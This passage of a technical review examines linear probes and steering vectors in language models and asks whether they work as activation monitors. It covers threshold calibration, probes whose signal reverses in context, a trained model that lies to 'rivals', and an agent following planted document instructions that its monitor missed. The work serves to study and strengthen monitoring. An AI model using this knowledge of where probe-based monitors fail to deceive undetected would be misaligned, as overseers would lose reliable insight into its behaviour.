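Much of the pattern follows if the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. A direction's relative effect is then its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder the model can be pushed along it for the same size of side effect. Directions near the best probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 and allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so they should steer less. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every case. The predictions were too low for sentiment and for Gemma, where some of the push perpendicular to the mean difference must also have affected the behaviour.

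Probes and steering vectors also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's AUROC above chance, while transferred mean differences, used as steering vectors, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. The probes kept 65% to 79% when performance was measured by the distance between the classes in standard deviations. By that measure, probes still kept more than steering vectors did in nine of the twelve cases, so a direction that transfers well for monitoring may not transfer as well for steering.

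### Comparing directions and comparing behaviours

These results may seem to contradict the finding of Braun and of Bhattarai and Alhanai that better-separated behaviours are easier to steer. But Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for one concept, while the other studies compared different behaviours and always steered along the mean difference. Both results can hold at once, as in this invented example:

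| Behaviour and direction | AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A, mean difference | 0.90 | 10 |
| Behaviour A, probe | 0.98 | 4 |
| Behaviour B, mean difference | 0.60 | 3 |
| Behaviour B, probe | 0.95 | 1 |

Along the mean difference, behaviour A is better separated and easier to steer than behaviour B. But within each behaviour, the direction with better separation has a weaker steering effect. Separation can therefore help a researcher guess which behaviours will respond to steering, but maximising AUROC is a poor way to choose a steering direction.

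It is less clear why separation predicts steering across behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation reflects how well the mean difference recovers the true direction of the behaviour. They built artificial activations from a known direction plus many other features. Separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, but only −0.33 with the number of other features active at once.

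Part of this result follows from sampling error. If the other features vary independently in every activation, and a researcher averages N activations per class, then

cosine² ≈ R / (R + 1/N),

where R is their separation measure, computed from the true mean difference. With N at 100, the cosine is about 0.95 when R is 0.1 and 0.30 when R is 0.001. In matched pairs, however, much of the variation cancels, and the earlier study by Braun and colleagues found that a few hundred pairs gave almost the same vector each time. Sampling error therefore can't explain much of the difference between real behaviours with that many pairs. A lasting contaminant, such as prompt format, could still pull a stable vector away from the behaviour.

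The length of the vector may also explain this. The predicted effect g · v grows with the length of v, and so does the separation between the classes if their spread stays the same. Braun added each mean difference at its original length, and the more steerable datasets tended to have longer difference vectors, so some of them probably got a larger push. Length can't be the whole explanation, because better-separated datasets also had fewer answers that moved the wrong way, and length doesn't affect which way a small push moves an answer. These studies report correlations, so they don't show that making a behaviour more separable would make it easier to steer.

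### From separation to steering

The argument from separation is that a direction gives high scores to inputs with the concept, so raising an activation's score should make the model act as if the concept were present. This argument has the same gaps as the one from matched differences, and others of its own. The direction may track a correlate of the concept, as when a probe trained on true statements about cities and false ones about animals detects the topic. Adding that direction might make the model write more about cities, but there is no reason to expect its statements to be true more often. Even if the probe tracks the concept, its weights may be a filter, with large entries that serve only to cancel other content.

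A direction can also detect a concept reliably yet suppress it when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Their paper, *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, covers three models and five concepts, including corrigibility, wealth-seeking and truthfulness. For each head, they computed the mean difference between its outputs for the concept's answer letter and for the other letter on the same multiple-choice questions. They then steered heads whose vectors had high AUROCs, one at a time, at more than 40 strengths, and discarded strengths that damaged the answers.

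For each combination of model and concept, three vectors were selected that strongly promoted the concept when added, along with three "inverted" vectors that strongly suppressed it. The vectors were selected on one set of questions and measured again on another, where many of the inverted vectors still had strong effects. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, but wealth-seeking fell steadily as the steering strength went from negative to positive. Inverted vectors were found in every combination tested, but this selection doesn't show how common they are.

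A thermostat shows how this kind of reversal is possible. Its sensor reads high in a warm room, but warming the sensor by hand turns off the heating and makes the room colder. Whether anything similar happens in these models is unknown.

Inverted vectors are a problem for matched differences too, because Torop and colleagues built these vectors from two answers to the same question. By the limit derived earlier, an AUROC of 0.97 on complete pairs guarantees a paired accuracy of at least 75%, so the answer with the concept would score higher in most pairs even though adding the vector had the opposite effect. These failures differ from the ones Braun studied, in which steering backfired on individual questions and mostly in poorly separated datasets. An inverted vector reverses the average effect, so changing its sign can make it useful.

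Torop and colleagues found a way to choose a steering vector's sign without generating any answers. They steered one head and measured how the scores of later heads changed, scoring each later head along its own mean difference. The average change tended to be positive for ordinary vectors and negative for inverted ones, and its sign classified 82% of the 90 selected vectors correctly. They then applied the test to Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers the heads with the highest AUROCs. Reversing the vectors for the heads that the test identified as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 comparisons, by 0.9% to 138%, and all three exceptions were in Qwen. The test still relies on an intervention, since it requires steering the model.

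### Perfect detection with weak control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Gemma 2 2B often invents an answer. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000, tested by leaving out one question at a time. The mean difference between the two sets also separated them perfectly. But adding this difference to steer the model made it refuse less often and invent more answers.

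Perfect separation here might partly reflect the unusual spelling of invented names. Galeone and colleagues reply that an attention head also distinguished obscure real things from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. That makes spelling a less likely explanation, though obscure names can also look unusual. Either way, the inputs differed in whether the thing exists, while the desired behaviour was refusal. A model can represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer, so this vector had no guaranteed link to refusal.

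They also built directions from the output vectors that score possible next tokens. One direction, which they call a detection direction, contrasted cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals of the 50 real questions. They built a separate refusal direction from words such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 in the four models they compared. They interpret this as a consistent gap between detection and control.

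The choice of words could account for much of that figure. Both directions add the vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while the vector for "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the output vectors were perpendicular to each other and equally long, these three shared words would give a cosine of 0.11. They would also make the cosine similar across models. The reversal with the mean difference is therefore better evidence of a gap than the cosine is.

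Galeone and colleagues next rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 questions about real things. These gains are relative to no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. When they varied the angle on 20 invented things, the refusal rate stayed between 80% and 90%, including at zero degrees, compared with 60% without steering.

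Their positive case was output format. When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block markers. They subtracted the output vector of the code-block marker from that of the opening brace that begins plain JSON. The resulting direction separated activations that led to the two formats. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer, while all the JSON remained valid and all the answers correct. The push needed was only 0.6% of the activation's length. None of 100 random directions removed the markers.

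Galeone and colleagues' direction was more likely to work because they built it by subtracting the marker's output vector from the brace's. The model's last step scores each token with its output vector, so pushing activations along this direction raises the brace's score relative to the marker's. Late activations already point toward the token the model is about to write, so the same direction also detects the choice. In a separate test, they copied activations from runs that produced plain JSON into runs that would have used a code block. This removed the markers in all ten cases, which is direct evidence that later layers use something in those activations to determine the format. The direction that worked was nearly perpendicular to the mean difference between activations for the two formats, so a direction can control the format without being close to one built another way.

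### What the angle between two directions shows

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, relied on a similar angle, the one between a probe and a mean difference. They trained probes to detect which of four values a climate question involves: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. They also computed a mean difference for each value by asking the same questions with and without a persona that emphasises it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between each probe and its mean difference ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Only the cosine for accuracy, 0.093, clearly exceeded what random directions would give.

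Pan and colleagues call the probes "causally inert", but their steering results contradict this. They had another model judge whether each steered response emphasized the chosen value more than an unsteered response did, then subtracted the corresponding rate for the other three values from the rate for the chosen value. In the smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, this net effect was 5.8 percentage points for the probes and 5.9 for the uncorrected mean differences. The low cosines are also unsurprising, because a probe for whether a question involves social justice has a different target from a vector for answering as someone who cares about it.

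The cosine between a probe and a mean difference also depends on the units of each activation entry, which are arbitrary. In the two-entry example, the mean difference (1, 0.3) and the discriminant (0.01, 30) have a cosine of 0.29. Dividing each entry of the activation by its standard deviation changes the mean difference to (0.1, 3). The probe's weights must then be multiplied by the same standard deviations to keep its scores unchanged, which also gives (0.1, 3). The cosine is now 1, although the probe makes exactly the same predictions and later weights could compensate so that the model behaves identically. A small angle makes it more likely that one direction will work in place of the other in a given model, but a large angle doesn't mean that the two are unrelated.

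### Controls for a steering claim

Neither kind of evidence establishes control, so a steering claim depends on how carefully researchers test the intervention. They can use random directions of equal size to measure how much any push would change the model's output. In a further experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward saying that they didn't know an answer. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the rate of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction with the same side effect. Steering also turned 3% to 11% of another group of wrong answers into correct ones, but the random direction corrected 6% to 9%. These corrections are therefore better explained as small disturbances to answers that were nearly tied than as a recovery of hidden knowledge.

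One random direction can be unusually weak or strong, so researchers should test many. If none of 100 random directions has as large an effect as the chosen vector, the p-value is about 0.01. The random vectors should match the chosen one in how much they disturb the model as well as in length, since vectors of equal length can disturb it by very different amounts. Sign-flipped vectors are a poor substitute for random ones, as explained earlier.

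Both adding and subtracting a steering vector helps separate control of the behaviour from damage to the model. Let E₊ be the change in behaviour after adding the vector and E₋ the change after subtracting it. Then (E₊ − E₋)/2 measures the effect that reverses with the sign, and (E₊ + E₋)/2 measures the effect common to both interventions.

| Vector | E₊ | E₋ | Reverses with the sign | Common to both signs |
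|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, from Panickssery and colleagues | +0.26 | −0.12 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Passing tests, from Miglani and colleagues | −0.045 | −0.135 | +0.045 | −0.09 |

The corrigibility vector mostly acted as intended. Miglani and colleagues' vector had some effect in the intended direction, but the damage common to both signs was twice as large as that effect. For an inverted vector, the part of the effect that reverses with the sign would be negative.

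Steering should also work in new contexts, including topics, prompt formats and kinds of answer that researchers did not use to choose the vector, its layer or its strength. Removing one instruction cut the effect of Gemma's truthfulness vector by two-thirds. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model, while the larger Gemma 2 9B was resistant to the same intervention. Researchers should also report how many inputs moved the wrong way, because an average can hide them.

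Side effects need a separate test, because a vector can increase other behaviours along with the intended one. A vector that disturbs neutral sentences only slightly may still cause a large disturbance on the task or make longer answers less fluent. Pan and colleagues found that their mean differences for the four values overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 in the smaller model, so steering toward one value also steered toward the others. They made each steering vector perpendicular to the other three directions, which raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from less emphasis on the other values. The steered response emphasised the intended value more in 56.8% of comparisons, up only slightly from 55.2%.

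A plain instruction is another useful comparison because it is often an easier way to change a model's behaviour. Asking the model to emphasise the chosen value gave a net effect of 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from the 14.0 points for corrected steering. Combining the instruction with corrected steering at a newly chosen strength gave a net effect of 27.7 points.

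## What each kind of evidence supports about monitoring

High paired accuracy doesn't show that a monitor will work well, because a monitor scores each input without its partner and applies one threshold to all traffic. Population separability is more relevant, but AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, whereas engineers usually have to set a monitor's threshold high so that few harmless inputs exceed it.

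### One threshold for all traffic

In the earlier normal model, the averages of the two classes lie δ standard deviations apart. If an engineer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The monitor then catches a share

Φ(δ − 2.33)

of the true cases. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a δ of 0.95, so the monitor catches Φ(−1.37), or about 8.5%.

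The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common true cases are. The table assumes a million inputs, 1,000 of which are true cases.

| AUROC | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 13 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 85 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.98 | 718 | 9,990 | 6.7% |

The first two AUROCs come from the earlier examples with large and moderate content offsets, which both had a paired accuracy of 97.7%. A researcher who knew only the paired accuracy couldn't tell whether the monitor would perform like the first, like the second, or much better than either.

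Even the monitor with an AUROC of 0.98 raises about 14 false alarms for every case it catches. For half of its flags to be right, the engineer would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.03%, and the monitor would then catch only 30% of true cases. This problem doesn't show up on test sets with equal numbers of each class, where 99% of the same monitor's flags would be right at a 1% false-alarm rate.

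A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only triggers a second check. A slower, more accurate model would then examine about 1% of the traffic instead of all of it, but it would not receive the 28% of true cases that the first monitor missed.

### Thresholds on real data

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on one group of harmless examples and tested them on another. In two settings, the monitors caught more true cases than the normal model predicts. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with features of the text, had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught 64% of the true cases and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the other inputs. The normal model predicts that it would catch 48% at that false-alarm rate. A similar monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse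 a request, caught 72% at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, where the normal model predicts 57%.

Monitoring worked much less well in the third setting. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read documents containing planted instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was too high for the test data.

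Thresholds can also produce more false alarms than intended. In the same setting, the thresholds for Gao's three main monitors were meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0%. For the monitor that used only activations, Gao calculates that an overshoot this large would occur about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets of cases evidently differed, even though both came from one benchmark.

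Counting false alarms by case also makes a large difference. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

This depends on how many checks a task involves and how closely their scores are related, so an AUROC computed over single checks doesn't measure it.

An engineer needs many harmless examples to be confident that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless inputs. The chance that more than 5% of all harmless inputs exceed it is 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% when m is 59. A 1% limit requires 299 examples, and a 0.03% limit requires about 10,000. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent examples. In the fourth setting, a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless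 examples for calibration. That was too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold, although the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.87.

Comparing monitors by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. When Gao retrained the activation monitor for refusals to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% false-alarm limit, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory result on test data Gao had already examined, and a version designed for a 5% limit caught fewer refusals than before.

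### Whether the training data cover the traffic

A held-out AUROC supports a monitoring claim only if the test inputs resemble those the monitor will receive in use, the label isn't confounded, and the score means the same thing in new contexts. The first condition is hard to meet because engineers often have few real examples of what they want to detect, so they usually ask a language model to write some.

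Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied how many synthetic examples a probe needs. Four language models wrote labelled conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, mainly with activations from Gemma 3 27B, and tested them on 14 other datasets, each covering one kind of conversation. For instruction-following, one dataset covered unjustified refusals and another covered replies that contradicted a supplied document.

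When the writing models had a description of the kinds of conversation in the test data, probes for the first two concepts needed few training examples. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered their average AUROC by at most 0.06. The same cut lowered it by 0.08 to 0.21 for instruction-following probes.

The difference came mainly from how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on another. The second column gives the number of synthetic examples of the right kind that produced half of the eventual improvement. The third shows how many times more examples the probe needed when the training set mixed all the kinds. The last two give the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

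| Concept | Examples of the right kind | Increase with a mixed set | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | About 1 time | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | About 2 times | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 11 | About 5 times | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For all three concepts, each kind of example was about equally easy for a probe to learn. But training a probe on unjustified refusals does little to help it recognize when a response contradicts a document, whereas training it on almost any high-stakes situation helps it recognize others. Instruction-following needs more data than the other concepts, and Checkervarty attributes 79% of that gap in synthetic data and 66% in real data to this lack of transfer.

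Engineers can run the same test before they have seen any traffic by generating examples of each kind of conversation they expect and checking whether a probe trained on one kind works on the others. The result may be too optimistic, since for every concept, probes transferred worse between real conversations than between synthetic ones.

If synthetic examples imitate real conversations poorly, generating more of them doesn't fix the problem. With synthetic examples of the right kind, the probes' AUROCs levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for real examples. Small differences in AUROC matter a great deal at a strict threshold. Under the normal model with a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches 56% of true cases, while one with 0.99 catches 83%. A training set large enough to bring the AUROC close to its plateau may therefore still be too small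 for a monitor.

### A label with two meanings

Good coverage doesn't help if the label coincides with something else throughout the training data. In the earlier probes for evaluation awareness, the label coincided with prompt format. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined a case relevant to lie detection, in which the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give.

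Jayabahu set up a game in which the system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, and the value each letter stands for changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter.

With an ally, the secret value and the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe trained only on these trials is the same as a probe trained on them to predict the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the secret value equals one minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer.

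A version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reinforcement learning to play this game lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs for the secret value on rival trials. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer was therefore 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the secret value in all three runs.

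The second result shows that the secret value was still linearly readable, though the first could easily lead a researcher to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. Reversing the first probe's score would also have recovered the value on rival trials, but anyone using the probe as a monitor would need to know whether the user was an ally or a rival to decide when to reverse it.

To distinguish a representation of the secret value from one of the prescribed answer, the training data need trials in which the two differ. More matched pairs from ally trials wouldn't have helped. When two ally trials differ only in whether the secret value is 0 or 1, the prescribed answer changes with it, so the difference vectors could match perfectly under either interpretation.

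The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed training set was also larger (700 trials instead of roughly 350) and Jayabahu didn't compare sets of equal size. The mixed set also included labelled examples of the model lying to rivals, which engineers may not have for a model that no one has yet caught lying.

The game is also much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of it instead of something the model had worked out. Jayabahu partly addressed this with a version where the model had to compare two quantities to infer the value. In one Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests it wasn't reading a copied token. But none of the models lied reliably in that version.

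The labels' agreement also doesn't determine which meaning a probe will follow. Two models trained on the game gave rivals the same value every time, whatever the secret was. Probes trained on these models' ally trials still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret value on rival trials. A low score on new contexts is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth. Nor does a high score on the original contexts give more than weak evidence that a probe will detect the truth in other contexts.

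### Directions that change with context

A probe can also fail because the activations for the same statement change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to recognise the correct answers. They then measured how much higher the probe scored the correct answer than the incorrect answer to the same question. This difference is the within-pair shift, so the content offset can't cause a change in its sign.

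In their first test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe then scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. As in Jayabahu's game, the probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data and kept the factually correct answers as the labels.

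The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model gradually took on the role of a spiritual guide who taught about chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe began to score incorrect answers to chakra questions higher than correct ones, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but stayed at 95% on general questions. A monitor using this probe to catch false statements would have tended to pass false claims about chakras and flag true ones.

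The probe may still have detected a real property of the model. When a script had the model argue both sides of a debate about machine consciousness, the scores moved back and forth with its role. Stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its stored knowledge. Even if they are right, a monitor still can't use the score as a measure of factual accuracy.

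The tests covered only a few conversations, so the results don't show how often such reversals happen in ordinary use. The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, while the 4B version changed little. Testing only on general questions would have missed the problem even in the largest model, because the score reversed mainly on questions about the conversation's topic.

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied the effect of adding a relevant document to a prompt. For each statement, they asked a model to argue for it and against it, then subtracted the activation for the false position from the activation for the true one. They computed these differences with and without the document in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

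In the early layers, the two difference vectors for a statement were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in the middle layers, then stayed about the same or moved apart again, depending on the model and dataset. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than documents that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory documents rotated the difference vector by 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random or irrelevant text.

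These angles suggest that documents supplied during use need their own tests, but they don't directly show that a fixed probe would fail. Two difference vectors can be far apart in angle and still share a shift along the probe's direction. Lampinen and colleagues provide stronger evidence against a fixed probe because they measured its scores and found reversals.

Retraining the probe for each context can cause a different problem. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction that told the same Llama model to deceive rivals. For one version, a probe trained on that version's ally trials had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe trained on another version and not retrained had an AUROC of 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on that version's held-out ally trials. A researcher who retrained the probe each time might conclude that the instruction had reversed the model's representation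 of truth, when much of the difference came from the probe.

An unchanged probe isn't always better, though. In one model, a direction from the game with a stated value fell to an AUROC of 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Engineers checking whether their monitor still works have to test the unchanged probe. Retraining can then help show whether the information is still readable by some other rule.

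### Using matched pairs to choose the training data

Matched pairs can help build a monitor, even though the monitor won't be given pairs in use, because they balance content across the classes. In Checkervarty's tests of harmful replies, three of the four datasets pair each user message with a harmful and a harmless reply. A probe that only detects dangerous topics would score at chance on these datasets, but it might appear to detect harm well on unmatched conversations.

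Pairs are most useful when they vary the suspected confound as well as the concept, as did the earlier design that crossed truth with negation and the rival trials in Jayabahu's game. Researchers can then train an ordinary probe on all the inputs, with one threshold, so that it has to learn a rule that classifies each input without comparing it to its partner.

Balancing the pairs removes only the confounds that researchers have thought of. Adding opposite-day prompts removed one ambiguity from the factuality probe, but its scores still reversed in the conversation about chakras. Balanced pairs also don't show how harmless inputs are distributed in ordinary traffic, so engineers need separate samples of real traffic to set the monitor's threshold.

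*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains probes on affirmative statements, tests them on negated statements about the same facts, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. That threshold is reasonable for testing whether some common direction exists, but it is too low for monitoring. Under the normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only 1.6% of true cases, while flagging at random at the same rate would catch 1%.

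### Building the partner at run time

Another option is to create the missing partner when the input arrives. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which does this for yes-or-no questions and trains its probe without labels. For "Are cats mammals?", CCS creates one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and records the activations for both.

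The method first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". This removes the constant effect of the answer word. A linear probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that its answer is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

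The first term encourages the two probabilities to add up to one, since exactly one answer should be true. The second prevents the probe from satisfying this by giving 0.5 to everything. To answer a question, CCS computes

½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

and chooses "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, so the decision is a comparison within a pair. Accuracy figures for CCS are therefore paired accuracies, and they don't show that one threshold on p⁺ alone would work. The first training term does favour separability, however. It is small only if partners lie at about equal distances on opposite sides of one threshold, which requires small content offsets.

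Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. When they put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A monitor that stays accurate when the model's answers get worse could detect when an answer contradicts information in the model's activations.

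### What the comparison assumes

CCS relies on exactly one of the two answers being true, but many monitoring problems don't have this structure. An engineer could have another model rewrite each suspicious request as a harmless one and compare the scores. But if the original request was already harmless, neither version is harmful, and choosing the higher score would still flag one of them. The monitor would need a threshold on the size of the difference, although subtracting the scores would still largely cancel the content offset.

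The averaging step also works poorly when the target is rare. Suppose writing "Yes" instead of "No" changes the score by k + D when "Yes" is correct and by k − D when "No" is correct. With equal numbers of each, the average change is k, and subtracting it leaves D or −D. If "Yes" is correct only once in a thousand questions, the average is k − 0.998D. Subtracting it leaves only −0.002D for a typical "No" question, so a little noise would put nearly half of all questions on the wrong side of the threshold. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which avoids this but requires labels. Choosing a different threshold would also require labelled examples.

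The training objective doesn't specify which side of the probe means "true" either. Burns and colleagues report accuracy for whichever choice scores higher. They also describe how, in principle, the right choice could be identified from how truth behaves when statements are joined with "and". In practice, a few labelled questions would usually be enough to identify it.

The most serious assumption is that the probe will find truth rather than some other property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective can't guarantee this. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, can be given a value h of 1 or 0. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has probabilities that add up to one, and one of them is always zero. Both terms of the objective are then zero, so the probe is optimal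 even though it ignores whether the answer is true.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that called a film review positive or negative. Using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS predicted the review's sentiment no better than chance, and in many runs it perfectly identified which word they had added.

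The added word, "Banana" or "Shed", was the same in both members of each pair, but it didn't cancel out because it changed the effect of writing "positive" instead of "negative". A shared feature can therefore still affect the difference within a matched pair if it interacts with the feature that differs.

A more realistic version added a character called Alice, who gave an opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Whether an answer agrees with Alice does change within each pair, so her opinion is an ordinary confound. This confound would be a particular problem for a monitor, because real conversations often include the user's opinion.

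Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS often works anyway. They removed each training term separately and found that the second mattered more. On statements comparing numbers, accuracy stayed at 100% without the first term but fell to 66% without the second. The second term favours directions in which activations vary a lot, and in carefully built pairs the intended difference is often one of the largest sources of variation.

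They argue that the aim should be relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two partners' scores varies little compared with the scores themselves. After centring, that sum is twice the content offset, so they look for a direction where the offset is small relative to the shift. They solve for such directions with linear algebra, which avoids the random starting point that made CCS's accuracy vary from 49% to 90% on one dataset. Their method also ranks all directions, so a researcher can see whether one or several stand out.

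The leading direction helps explain why CCS did little better than chance on a dataset about causes and effects. It tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, because the two choices often differed in that way as well as in correctness. The second direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time, but without labels, a monitor could not have known from the ranking to use it.

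More statements per question can provide a further check. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, matched harmful statements with safe ones and added both "Yes" and "No" to each. A consistent probe that accepts the safe statement should also reject the harmful one. They tested 16 models and included a control that replaced "not" with a meaningless marker. The replacement worsened results only in models that had separated the statements consistently. This drop shows that the wording of the negation mattered, but not that the probe used its meaning, because a probe that only detected "not" would also do worse without it. The study's other pairs, which express the safe view in different words, are a better test of whether the probe used meaning.

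Run-time partners also don't protect a monitor from changes in context. Lampinen and colleagues trained 100 CCS probes and kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on general questions without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on those general questions, which the labelled probes still handled well.

### The cost of a partner

A run-time partner requires the model to process extra text, which an ordinary probe does not, but this often takes less computation than one might expect. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" before probing a version of GPT-4o. This improved accuracy, especially when they had few training examples or tested on a different kind of text than they trained on. If the question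 comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every category the monitor checks.

Their method adds a question instead of a partner, so it doesn't cancel the content offset. But CCS can save computation in the same way in models that process text from left to right, because its two texts are identical until the answer. A harmless rewrite of a request takes much more computation, since another model has to write it and the monitored model then has to process it. An engineer could limit that computation by creating partners only for inputs that an ordinary probe has already flagged. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that would be roughly one input in a hundred. The comparison could remove some of the false alarms, but it couldn't recover cases the first probe had missed.
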